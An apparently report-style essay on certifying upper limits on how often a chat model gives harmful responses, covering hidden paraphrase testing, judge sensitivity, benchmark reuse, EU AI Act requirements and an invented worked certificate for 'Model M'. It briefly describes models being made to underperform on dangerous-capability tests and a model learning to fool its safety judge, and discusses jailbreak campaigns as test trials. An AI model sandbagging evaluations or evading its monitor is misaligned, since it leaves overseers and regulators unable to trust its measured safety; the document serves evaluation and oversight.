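The 90th percentile almost eliminates isolated false alarms. It also stabilizes as the tester draws more wordings from the same source, so scores based on 50 and 500 wordings are roughly comparable. But a developer could leave two wordings out of 20 failing every time and still score zero, even if those were the only wordings users sent.

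A quantile gives a bound if the tester computes it over real requests instead of a list of wordings. If the 90th percentile for an intent is q, at most 10% of requests have a harm rate above q, so the overall rate for that intent is at most 0.9q + 0.1. This holds only while users keep making requests in the same way. A tester can also lower a quantile over a list by adding wordings that the model refuses. If three of 20 wordings in a class fail, adding 20 harmless-looking paraphrases that the model refuses would lower the 90th percentile from 1 to 0.

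The mean estimates harm in ordinary use if its weights match how often people send each wording, and false alarms raise it by no more than the judge's false-alarm rate. But it can hide concentrated failures. Maple and colleagues tested eight models on plain harmful prompts and on the same prompts rewritten with jailbreak techniques. The average rate of violating responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, but the rate fell for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. If an intent counts as failed when at least one attack succeeds, each of these three models could still have failed on more intents than it did with the plain prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so with rewordings that lowered its average.

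## Drawing a bound from hidden paraphrases after the model is fixed

The worst-case scores discussed so far come from a list of wordings, and a developer that knows the list can train on it. Hidden paraphrases are rewordings that a tester draws after the model is fixed and keeps from its developer. With them, the tester can put an upper limit on the share of wordings that make the model fail, and tuning can't make this limit false. However, the limit gives little information about the worst wording.

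### The procedure

1. The developer freezes the model, together with its system prompt, filters and sampling settings.
2. The tester states a generator, which is a weighted list of intents and a program that rewords an intent at random.
3. The tester draws an intent and then a wording, n times over, using random numbers that the developer never sees. People discard any wording that has lost its intent before anyone sees how the model responds.
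4. The model responds once to each prompt, and the judge marks each response.
5. The tester computes an upper limit on the flagged rate q, the chance that the judge flags the response to a random draw.

If each draw has probability q of being flagged, the chance of no flags in n independent draws is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 3,000 draws without a flag, the limit is about 0.1%. If there are some flags, the tester uses the Clopper-Pearson limit, which is the value of q at which the chance of getting that many flags or fewer falls to 5%. Three flags in 3,000 draws give a limit of 0.26%, and ten give 0.56%.

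The bound holds however the developer trained the model, because a frozen model has a fixed q and the tester draws paraphrases independently of the model. The generator can be public. A developer could use it to make a million paraphrases and train the model to refuse them all, but if that works, q really has fallen. A tester who looks for lower scores on held-back items can miss tuning when the gains carry over to those items, as Olmo 3's did on MuSR, but the bound still holds.

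The draws themselves must stay secret until the developer has frozen the model, because a lookup model could otherwise pass the test.

The limit is on the flagged rate, so the tester still has to divide it by the judge's sensitivity to get a limit on the harm rate. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a flagged rate of at most 0.1% means a harm rate of at most about 0.11% on the generator's prompts.

A limit of 0.1% on the flagged rate still allows some wordings to fail. If the generator can produce a million equally likely wordings, 1,000 of them could get a harmful response every time. The limit also applies to the average over intents. With 370 equally weighted intents, a model could fail on 37% of the wordings of one intent, refuse everything else, and still have a flagged rate of 0.1%. A tester who is worried about one intent in particular needs a separate set of draws for it.

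### Blind tries and clever searches

A class maximum rises with the number of wordings tested. If the wordings are fresh draws, the chance that at least one of k wordings fails is also the chance that a user gets a harmful response within k blind tries. If 1% of an intent's wordings fail, this chance is 63% after 100 tries. If 0.1% fail, it is about 10% after 100 tries and 63% after 1,000. A tester can therefore set k to the number of tries a user might make, such as 100, and report the score for that number.

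These figures assume that every intent has the same failure share. If the average is 1% because one intent in 100 always fails, a user with 100 tries succeeds on only 1% of intents. Spreading the failures evenly gives the highest possible success rate, so a tester who knows only the average can use these figures as a ceiling.

The tester can also directly measure the rate of success within 100 blind tries by drawing 300 intents at random and 100 fresh wordings of each. If the judge flags none of the 30,000 responses, the chance of success within 100 such tries is below 1%, with 95% confidence. About 30,000 single draws with no flagged responses would give the same limit by calculation, but the direct count gives a much tighter limit if a few intents account for all the failures.

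The bound doesn't cover a user who reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt, because that user isn't drawing prompts blindly from the generator and may find a rare failure in a few tries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, but safety fell for every model tested when testers used jailbreak prompts.

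A tester can include attackers who search for a working prompt by counting each whole campaign as one trial. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last response, has run one trial, not a hundred. Each independent trial would need a new campaign with a different operator or random seed. If 299 such campaigns all fail, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that attackers of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time.

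Few testers could run 299 expert campaigns, but a handful can still be informative. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. If it succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail. Testers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result.

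### From the generator to real users

Users don't write their requests with the tester's generator. As Kaur points out, a clean test therefore doesn't limit real harm without an assumption that links the generated paraphrases to users' requests.

One such assumption is a cap on how under-represented any real wording can be. Suppose that no wording is more than λ (lambda) times as common among real harmful requests as among the generator's draws. Each wording then adds at most λ times as much to the real harm rate H as it adds to the generator's, so

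H ≤ λq/s

where s is judge sensitivity. In the earlier sick-note example, users send the three wordings 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If the generator draws each a third of the time, the ratios are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, so λ is 1.5. A limit of 0.1% for the generator becomes 0.15% for real use, if the judge misses nothing.

If users send even one wording that the generator can't produce, λ is infinite. The tester can avoid this by choosing a value for λ and adding the share of requests that exceed it:

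H ≤ λq/s + v

Here v is the share of real harmful requests whose wordings are more than λ times as common in use as in the generator's output. This share replaces the untested share u and can be much smaller, because a generator can cover wordings that nobody has listed. With λ = 10, q = 0.1%, s = 0.9 and v = 2%, the bound is 3.1%.

### Estimating λ

Nobody can measure how common each whole sentence is, since most long sentences appear once or never. The best way to avoid this problem is to draw the test prompts from real harmful requests, so that λ starts at 1. Usually only the company that runs the chatbot has the logs to do this.

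With a modest sample of real requests, a tester can compare how common broad groups of requests are in real use and in the generator's output. Suppose 50% of real harmful requests are blunt, 30% are indirect and 20% use a fictional frame, while the generator's shares are 80%, 15% and 5%. Requests with a fictional frame are four times as common in real use, so λ is at least 4. The tester can remove this difference by sampling the groups in the same proportions as real use. Differences within each group are harder to remove, because users may frame their requests with plots that the generator never produces.

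To look for finer differences, the tester can train a classifier to tell real requests from generated ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a prompt a 90% chance of being real, and its probabilities are accurate, prompts like that are nine times as common in real use as among generated prompts. If the tester then applies the classifier to 300 new real requests and none has a ratio above 20, v is at most about 1% for λ = 20, with 95% confidence. This bound depends on the classifier's accuracy, and the classifier may overlook the features that make a model fail.

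Even a careful imitation can differ from the original in ways that matter. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes how researchers built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, largely because the new images came from a slightly different distribution. Imitating users with a generator is harder than rebuilding those test sets.

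The ratio can also change after release if a successful wording spreads. If the generator produces a wording once in a million draws and that wording comes to make up 1% of harmful requests, its ratio is 10,000. A tester who keeps λ at 10 then has to add that 1% to v, so someone has to keep monitoring real traffic.

### What a clean result shows

Kaur calculates how likely a clean result is at different harm rates. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100.

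| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to cut the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

A clean result on 520 independent prompts is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would get the same result more often than not. Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence for the rarest harms, because testing for them soon requires an impractical number of prompts.

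How much evidence is needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially considers some harm rate and half that rate equally likely. The regulator would need 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, and 9,204 if it is 0.1%.

Kaur also finds that a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single failure when 520 prompts have to distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.5%. Both results favour the lower rate here, because a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure is fewer than expected. The clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14, and the single failure by about 7. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the clean result still favours the lower rate, but the single failure favours the higher one and is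 the stronger evidence.

### Related prompts

All these figures assume independent draws. Many benchmarks instead contain families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between responses within a family. Suppose a tester draws 300 intents and writes ten wordings of each. With ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 3,000 prompts are worth about 1,580 independent ones, and a clean result gives a limit of about 0.19%.

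Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families. That model gives about 0.14% for this example. Both figures depend on ρ, which the tester can't estimate from a clean result because there are no failures to compare. The cautious choice is to assume that all ten wordings of an intent always get the same verdict. The test then counts as only 300 draws, and the limit is 1%.

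The procedure above avoids this problem if the tester wants a bound only for the listed intents. Each draw picks an intent afresh, so the draws are independent even if the same intent comes up several times. If the tester wants to generalise to intents not on the list, the number of intents matters again.

Responses to the same prompt are also related. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and reported that 4 prompts led to a response judged worse than a fixed refusal. That count gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a bad response. But users receive single responses, and readers can't calculate the rate for those because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 were bad.

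### Certifying the responses to one prompt

A test on hidden paraphrases samples only some of the model's possible responses to each prompt, so it can miss a rare harmful one. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on the chance of a harmful response from the model's next-token probabilities. Its program builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and an automatic judge classifies each completed response as safe or harmful. Suppose the responses completed so far have a combined probability of 0.70 for safe ones and 0.12 for harmful ones. The remaining 0.18 could be safe or harmful, so the chance of a harmful response is between 0.12 and 0.30. If the judge's verdicts are correct, this interval is certain to contain the true chance, and it narrows as the program continues.

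Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models for leaks of private email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, with 300 prompts per task. They called a prompt risky if the chance of a violating response was above 10%. On the toxicity task, their method used less computation than a sampling method and proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky. For Qwen3-4B, it proved 54 prompts risky and 142 safe, and left 104 undecided.

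They had sampled the prompts at random from a large set of requests combined with adversarial system prompts, so they could also draw conclusions about the whole set. For every model, at least 42% of the combinations in the privacy task were risky, with 95% confidence. An upper limit on risk has to count the undecided prompts as risky, and for Qwen3-4B on toxicity it would be a little under 60%.

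The main obstacle to using this method for safety benchmarks is response length. The experiments capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens, which is too short for a forged sick note, and the number of branches to explore grows quickly with length. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, and its bounds apply only to sampling at temperature 1.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches a similar tree but uses the model's internal activations to look first at branches that seem harmful. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses found gives a guaranteed lower limit on the chance of a harmful response. In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response and put the chance of one below about 5%. The tree search proved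 that the chance was at least 4 in 10 million.

A lower limit can show that a model is capable of a harmful response, but not that the model is safe. Some of the limits are also too small to matter in practice, such as the limit of about 2 in 100 trillion for one model.

### Certifying the average risk

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, calculate an upper limit on average risk from a sample of prompts. They define a response's risk as the probability a guard model gives that it is unsafe. If the guard gives zero risk to every response in a sample of 3,000, their formula gives a 95% limit of 0.1%, the same as for hidden draws, but it also works for risks between 0 and 1. In experiments with AdvBench and JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the measured risk stayed below the certified level of 10% in every configuration they tested.

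The guarantee requires later prompts to come from the same population as the sample, so a limit calculated on AdvBench applies to prompts like those in AdvBench. Kang and colleagues also propose a system that generates text, checks each claim with a guard model and rewrites the claims the guard flags. If the same guard then judges the responses to measure the risk, most of the remaining harmful responses will be ones it can't recognise. Its sensitivity to them could be close to zero, so such a system needs an independent judge.

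| Method | What it limits | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden draws | Flagged rate over a generator's prompts | A frozen model and secret draws | Real users may word requests differently |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Chance of a violating response to one prompt, from both sides | Token probabilities | Short responses only |
| Nazeri and colleagues | The same chance, from below | Token probabilities and activations | Can't show that a model is safe |
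| Kang and colleagues | Average risk according to a guard model | A sample from the population of interest | The guard may miss the harm that remains |

### Testing more than once

A developer whose model fails will want to fix it and try again. Suppose it can submit up to 20 models against the same 3,000 hidden prompts, learns only whether each one passed, and stops at the first clean result. Every result before the first pass is "failed", so the developer's plan amounts to a sequence of 20 models that doesn't otherwise depend on the prompts. The chance that at least one model with a flagged rate above q passes is at most 20 × (1 − q)^3000. For this to be no more than 5%, q has to be about 0.2%, which is twice the limit for a single attempt.

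More detailed feedback loosens the limit. If the tester reports each failure as one of ten grades, the developer can react differently to each grade and might submit any of about 10¹⁹ models over 20 rounds. The same calculation then gives a limit of about 1.5%. If the tester reveals which prompts failed, the developer can patch those prompts one by one, and a clean result may mean almost nothing.

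Drawing 3,000 new prompts for every submission solves most of this problem. The tester can then give as much feedback as it likes, since the developer can't use the old prompts to predict which new ones will be drawn. The limit stays at 0.2% because the developer still has 20 chances to get a lucky draw.

Most benchmarks reuse their hidden items and publish more than a pass or a fail. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied how large a hidden set must be to keep track of the best score among k submissions when each developer can learn from earlier results. With a single overall score, the required size grows in proportion to log k. If users can weight many criteria as they like, it can grow in proportion to √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the required size in the first case and can multiply it by ten in the second. The sizes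 differ because a submission can be the best under some weighting without being the best overall, so more submissions earn feedback about the hidden items.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked four capability benchmarks. Their program submitted thousands of systems, each of which randomly sent each prompt to one of two existing models. It then combined the choices that had scored well into a final system. This system never ranked first on held-back items, but it ranked first on the reused items in an average of 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new record scores. The average was 95.2% when the leaderboard also gave per-task results for any system that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task.

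Ordinary developers may do much less damage. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of over a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little serious overfitting from reuse, and the fall in accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets mostly had other causes. This is reassuring for researchers who compare models in good faith, but a bound also has to hold for a developer that does what Allouah and Duchi did.

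A team choosing between versions of a model can pick the winner on one set of prompts and test it on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to do this with a small set of items, by repeatedly splitting it into a part for choosing and a part for measuring. The result describes the whole process of choosing and releasing a version, so a bound for one frozen model still requires newly drawn prompts.

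### Leaks

Evaluators usually test a model by sending prompts to its developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce this risk. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a technical safeguard. Google DeepMind and several partners, including MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a secure computing environment that hid the test prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

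This matters most for prompts the tester wants to reuse. For a single test with fresh draws, it is enough that the developer can't change the model or its filters during the test. In both cases, the tester also has to confirm that the tested model is the one users get.

Tests through special access can also differ from ordinary use. MLCommons (2026) has agreements with AI companies that let it send thousands of harmful prompts without setting off their abuse detection. A company could recognise this traffic and give it more cautious responses. The test also leaves out any protection that abuse detection would give users.

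### How MLCommons splits its prompts

MLCommons has moved from open prompts to partly hidden ones. In 2024 it published all 43,090 prompts in the trial version of its benchmark. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) considered protecting future versions from tuning by withholding a random part of the prompts or delaying their release by about six months. But they worried that hidden prompts might reduce trust and make it harder for others to learn from the benchmark.

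For the full version, MLCommons had suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as it needed, then split them into a practice test and a hidden official test. At launch, it put a tenth of the practice set online and offered the rest on request. MLCommons says the benchmark now has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language.

Because the same suppliers wrote both sets, training on the practice prompts will probably improve the official score too. That score would still be a fair measure for prompts of that kind, though perhaps not for the requests real users send.

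The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses. A system that produced 11 violating responses to 12,000 prompts would meet this standard, but the 95% upper limit on its violation rate would be 0.15%. To have an upper limit below 0.1%, it could produce at most six. These limits assume that the prompts are independent draws from a larger population, which is only roughly true of prompts that suppliers wrote to a specification.

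The number of systems tested matters too. MLCommons lists 109 models tested across its family of benchmarks. If a tester published a 95% limit for each model, readers could expect up to about five of the limits to be wrong.

MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts and is building a system to replace old ones. The system will retire prompts that no longer separate good models from bad ones, for example because every model passes. This suits a benchmark that compares models, but replacing the prompts that every model passes makes the set harder, so a violation rate of 0.1% in one year isn't comparable to 0.1% in the next. Drawing new prompts from an unchanged generator would keep the rates comparable, and the tester could publish each set of prompts after the test.

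## Writing and checking a certificate: a worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a chat model, Model M, and a tester wants to publish a limit on how often it gives harmful responses. The tester has a list of 300 harmful intents, including the forged sick note, and runs two tests. The results in this example are invented.

### Two tests of one model

Test A uses a public benchmark with five paraphrases of each intent, or 1,500 prompts in all. Model M refuses every one, so its worst-case score E is 0. The tester estimates that these wordings account for 5% of real harmful requests, leaving an untested share u of 0.95. With a judge sensitivity s of 0.85, the bound is 0/0.85 + 0.95, or 95%.

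Test B uses hidden paraphrases. After the developer freezes the model, the tester draws 3,000 prompts from a generator that picks an intent uniformly at random and rewords it. The judge flags 6 of the 3,000 responses, or 0.2%, and the 95% upper limit on the flagged rate is about 0.39%.

To measure the judge's sensitivity, the tester needs many harmful responses, and Model M has produced very few. The tester runs the generator on a version of the model without safety training, and experts pick out 200 harmful responses. The judge flags 179 of them, which gives a 95% lower confidence limit of 0.85 on its sensitivity. Using this figure assumes that the judge is at least as sensitive to Model M's harmful responses as to these.

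The tester also assumes that λ is 5, meaning that no wording is more than five times as common among real harmful requests as in the generator's output. The bound is then

5 × 0.0039/0.85 = 0.023

or 2.3%. So the test with six flagged responses supports a bound about 40 times lower than the test with none.

Each of the two measured limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. A tester who wants 95% overall can calculate each limit at 97.5%, which raises the bound to about 2.6%. Neither confidence figure covers λ, because the tester assumed it.

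### Which input matters most

The table shows how the bound from Test B changes with λ and the judge's sensitivity.

| | Sensitivity 0.60 | Sensitivity 0.85 | Sensitivity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| λ = 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| λ = 20 | 13% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| λ = 100 | 66% | 46% | 42% |

λ matters most over these ranges. Improving the judge's sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.95 lowers the bound by only about a third. More testing doesn't help much either: with 60 flags in 30,000 draws, the bound at λ = 5 and a sensitivity of 0.85 would be 1.5%. The exception is a judge that the model has learned to fool. If sensitivity fell to 0.05, the bound at λ = 5 would be 39%.

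A λ of 5 also assumes that no intent makes up more than 1.7% of real harmful requests, because the generator gives each intent 1 in 300 of its draws. If forged sick notes made up 10% of those requests, λ would have to be at least 30, and the bound would be about 14%. The tester could fix this by drawing each intent as often as users ask for it, but would still have to justify λ for the wordings.

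The tester could check λ with a classifier that tells real requests from generated ones. If the check shows that at most 1% of real requests exceed the assumed λ, adding that 1% gives a bound of 3.3%. Because the 1% is a third measured limit, the joint confidence falls to 85%.

### The certificate

The tester could publish the result of Test B like this:

> At most 2.3% of single requests for the 300 intents on our published list get a harmful response from Model M, version 3.1, with system prompt 14 and output filter 6. After the developer froze this configuration, we drew 3,000 prompts from Generator G, version 2, and collected one response to each. Judge J, version 4, flagged 6 responses as harmful. We put its sensitivity at 0.85 or more, because it flagged 179 of 200 harmful responses from a version of the model without safety training. These two measurements give us at least 90% confidence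 in the 2.3% limit, assuming that Judge J detects Model M's harmful responses at least as well as it detects those from the version without safety training, and that no wording is more than five times as common in real harmful requests as in Generator G's output. The limit does not cover other intents, repeated attempts or later changes to the model, system prompt or filter.

The attempt budget is one request and one response. The certificate leaves out Test A, which adds nothing to the bound.

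The same data could also lead to claims that go too far. Here is one based on Test A:

> Model M gave no harmful responses to 1,500 test prompts, so we are 95% confident that its harm rate is below 0.2%.

Test A supports a limit of 95%, not 0.2%. The 0.2% figure would be right if the 1,500 prompts were independent draws made after the developer froze the model, the judge missed nothing, and users worded their requests as the generator does. But these prompts were public while the developer was still training the model, so it may have learned to refuse them in particular. They also come in groups of five with the same intent, so they are not independent.

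The second overclaim starts from the correct number:

> Independent testing shows that at most 2.3% of malicious users can get harmful help from Model M.

The limit applies to requests, and a user can send more than one. If 2.3% of requests succeed, a user who makes ten independent attempts could have up to a 21% chance of success, and one who makes 100 could have up to 90%. A user who learns from each refusal might do better. The sentence also leaves out the list of intents and the assumption about λ, so a reader would think the limit covers any harmful request.

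### Filling in a reporting template

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting a test that found no harmful responses. Most of the fields also suit a test that found a few. The table fills in some of them for Test B.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | One prompt |
| Sample size | 3,000 |
| Event count | 6 flagged responses |
| Responses per prompt | 1 |
| Correlation between related prompts | Not needed for the listed intents, since each draw picks an intent afresh |
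| Upper confidence limit | 0.39%, for the flagged rate |
| Likelihood ratio | About 6 to 1 in favour of a flagged rate of 0.2% over 0.4% |
| Match with real use | λ = 5, assumed |
| Results on unfamiliar kinds of attack | Not tested |

Kaur wants one completed template per harm category, which would improve on the certificate above. Suppose 30 of the 300 intents, and so about 300 of the draws, concern weapons. If all six flagged responses were in that group, the same calculation would give a bound of 23% for weapons, compared with 2.3% for the whole list.

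To support a bound that still holds after tuning, the template needs additional fields for judge sensitivity, the versions of the system prompt and filter, and whether the tester drew the prompts before or after the developer froze the model. It already includes the distance between the test prompts and real use, but this can't replace λ, because two sets of prompts can be close on average even if one contains a wording that never appears in the other.

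### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can check the arithmetic in a few minutes. It takes longer to find out whether the tester and developer followed the procedure.

| Failure | Signs of it |
|---|---|
| The tester chose the classes after seeing results | The final list of intents or the acceptance threshold is dated after the first responses. Most of the discarded wordings are ones that got harmful responses. |
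| The tester reused draws | An earlier report or submission contains the same prompts. Fresh draws produce many more flags. |
| The developer tuned the model on the judge | The developer used the judge, or a close copy, during training. People find more harm in unflagged responses than the stated sensitivity implies. |
| The developer changed the system prompt or filter after the test | The versions in the certificate don't match the live service. The same prompts now get noticeably different responses. |
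| Counts are missing | The report gives a percentage without the number of prompts or flagged responses. |

Choosing classes after seeing the responses can change the bound a lot when there are few failures. If the tester decided that four of the six flagged prompts weren't harmful requests, the bound would fall from 2.3% to 1.2%. The tester might be right about those four prompts, but should have discarded them beforehand.

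To check the judge, the reviewer can have people read a random 300 of the 2,994 unflagged responses. If the six flags are correct and the judge's sensitivity is 0.85, the judge missed only about one harmful response, so the sample will probably contain none. Finding two harmful responses would suggest that the judge missed about 20 and that its sensitivity is closer to 0.23.

Missing counts matter because a failure rate of 0.2% could come from 1 flag in 500 draws, 6 in 3,000 or 60 in 30,000. With the other inputs unchanged, these counts would give bounds of 5.6%, 2.3% and 1.5%.

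To catch later changes, Yu and colleagues recommend recording the system prompt, the judge's version and the scoring rules word for word, together with a checksum of the model's weights (a short code that changes if the weights do). An outside reviewer may need the developer's help to compare these records with the live service.

### What developers publish

Public reports have often lacked even the basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the results for related prompts were correlated. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so newer system cards (the reports developers publish with their models) may be more complete.

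The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compares eight developers' disclosures with the EU's expectations about how hard evaluators should try to bring out a model's abilities. At least one developer reported whether the model succeeded in any of five attempts, which is the kind of attempt budget a certificate needs. But these evaluations measure whether a model can do something dangerous, not how often it does something harmful for users, which is what a harm bound limits.

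Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ranked 24 models on a public leaderboard, *HELM Safety*, by their average score on five benchmarks. One tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions, and another includes harmless prompts that a model should answer. An average over such different tests isn't a harm rate, so it can't go into either formula. Kaiyom and colleagues also write that their benchmark can't designate a model as safe.

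### What EU rules accept

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. An annex to the Act also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results. Neither provision treats a benchmark score as proof that harm stays below some limit.

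Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's section on systemic risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A forged sick note would not count as one of these risks.

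The chapter lists benchmarks among the acceptable evaluation methods and requires evaluations to be rigorous. Its examples of good practice include using large enough samples and keeping test data out of training. But it sets no minimum sample size, confidence level or maximum harm rate, and a developer can give its risk estimate in words, such as "moderate".

Benchmark scores have the most direct effect when a developer wants to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The new model must score no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. The developer must also not foresee any materially different risk scenario or have any other reason to think the risk has materially increased. A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent external evaluation.

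This gives a developer a reason to make its model look less capable. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, describes experiments in which researchers got models to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on harmless tasks. Taking the worst harm score over paraphrases wouldn't catch this, because the misleading result is a low capability score.

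The Commission's chapter requires developers to report something closer to a certificate. A developer must explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, what safety margin it used, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. It must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a deliberate change to the model materially undermines the explanation, the developer must update the report before releasing the change.

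The chapter also protects hidden prompts by barring developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' test runs without permission. Outside evaluators gained closer access to some leading developers in late 2026, which could make it easier for them to run a test like Test B and confirm which version users get. To produce a bound, they would still need to draw fresh prompts, publish the counts and justify λ.

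The Commission can now check some of this itself. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give the Commission access to a model and how it appoints independent experts. The AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, with extra ones about Article 55 for models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

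It is less clear whether the EU has the staff and expertise to verify developers' results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims, including those about evaluation results.

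Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the Commission's research centre but don't speak for the Commission, reviewed about 110 studies of problems with benchmarks. They concluded that benchmarks can't be the main source of the safety assurances policymakers want, let alone the only one. This seems right for benchmarks as developers normally report them. A test like Test B could provide part of that assurance for a stated list of intents.

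### From harmful responses to harm in the world

The certificate limits the rate of harmful responses, but real-world harm also depends on how many requests people send, what they do with the responses, and how much damage results. If the next version of Model M has a bound half as high but receives three times as many harmful requests, the maximum number of harmful responses goes up by 50%.

Yu and colleagues make a similar point about toxicity scores, which measure how offensive a text is. Halving a model's score doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scores relate to effects on people. Most benchmarks also treat all failures as equally severe. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels on principled grounds. Under the certificate, a forged sick note and instructions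 for a weapon would each count as one harmful response.

Yu and colleagues extended their exposure estimates to include the cost of each failure, to show how a benchmark result might translate into damage. For a medium-sized platform, they estimated an expected liability of around $10,000 a year. Such an estimate can help a company budget for common, minor harms. It's much less useful for weapons advice, where one response could contribute to a disaster and there is little data on how likely that is.

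They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin. The certificate includes a similar margin. Its limit of 2.3% is about 12 times the observed rate of 0.2%, and a reader can see where each part of the margin comes from. But a failure rate isn't always a lower bound, because a benchmark made up of unusually effective jailbreaks could easily overstate how often ordinary harmful requests succeed.

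The certificate does not cover some kinds of harm. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for risks that their designers had already identified, and 68% use isolated, single-turn exchanges. Test B has both limitations, so it would miss a user who asks for the parts of a dangerous procedure in separate, harmless-looking questions.

The certificate can also overstate how much harm a model prevents. If Model M refuses a user who then gets the same forged letter from another model, Model M's rate of harmful responses is lower, but the employer still receives the letter.
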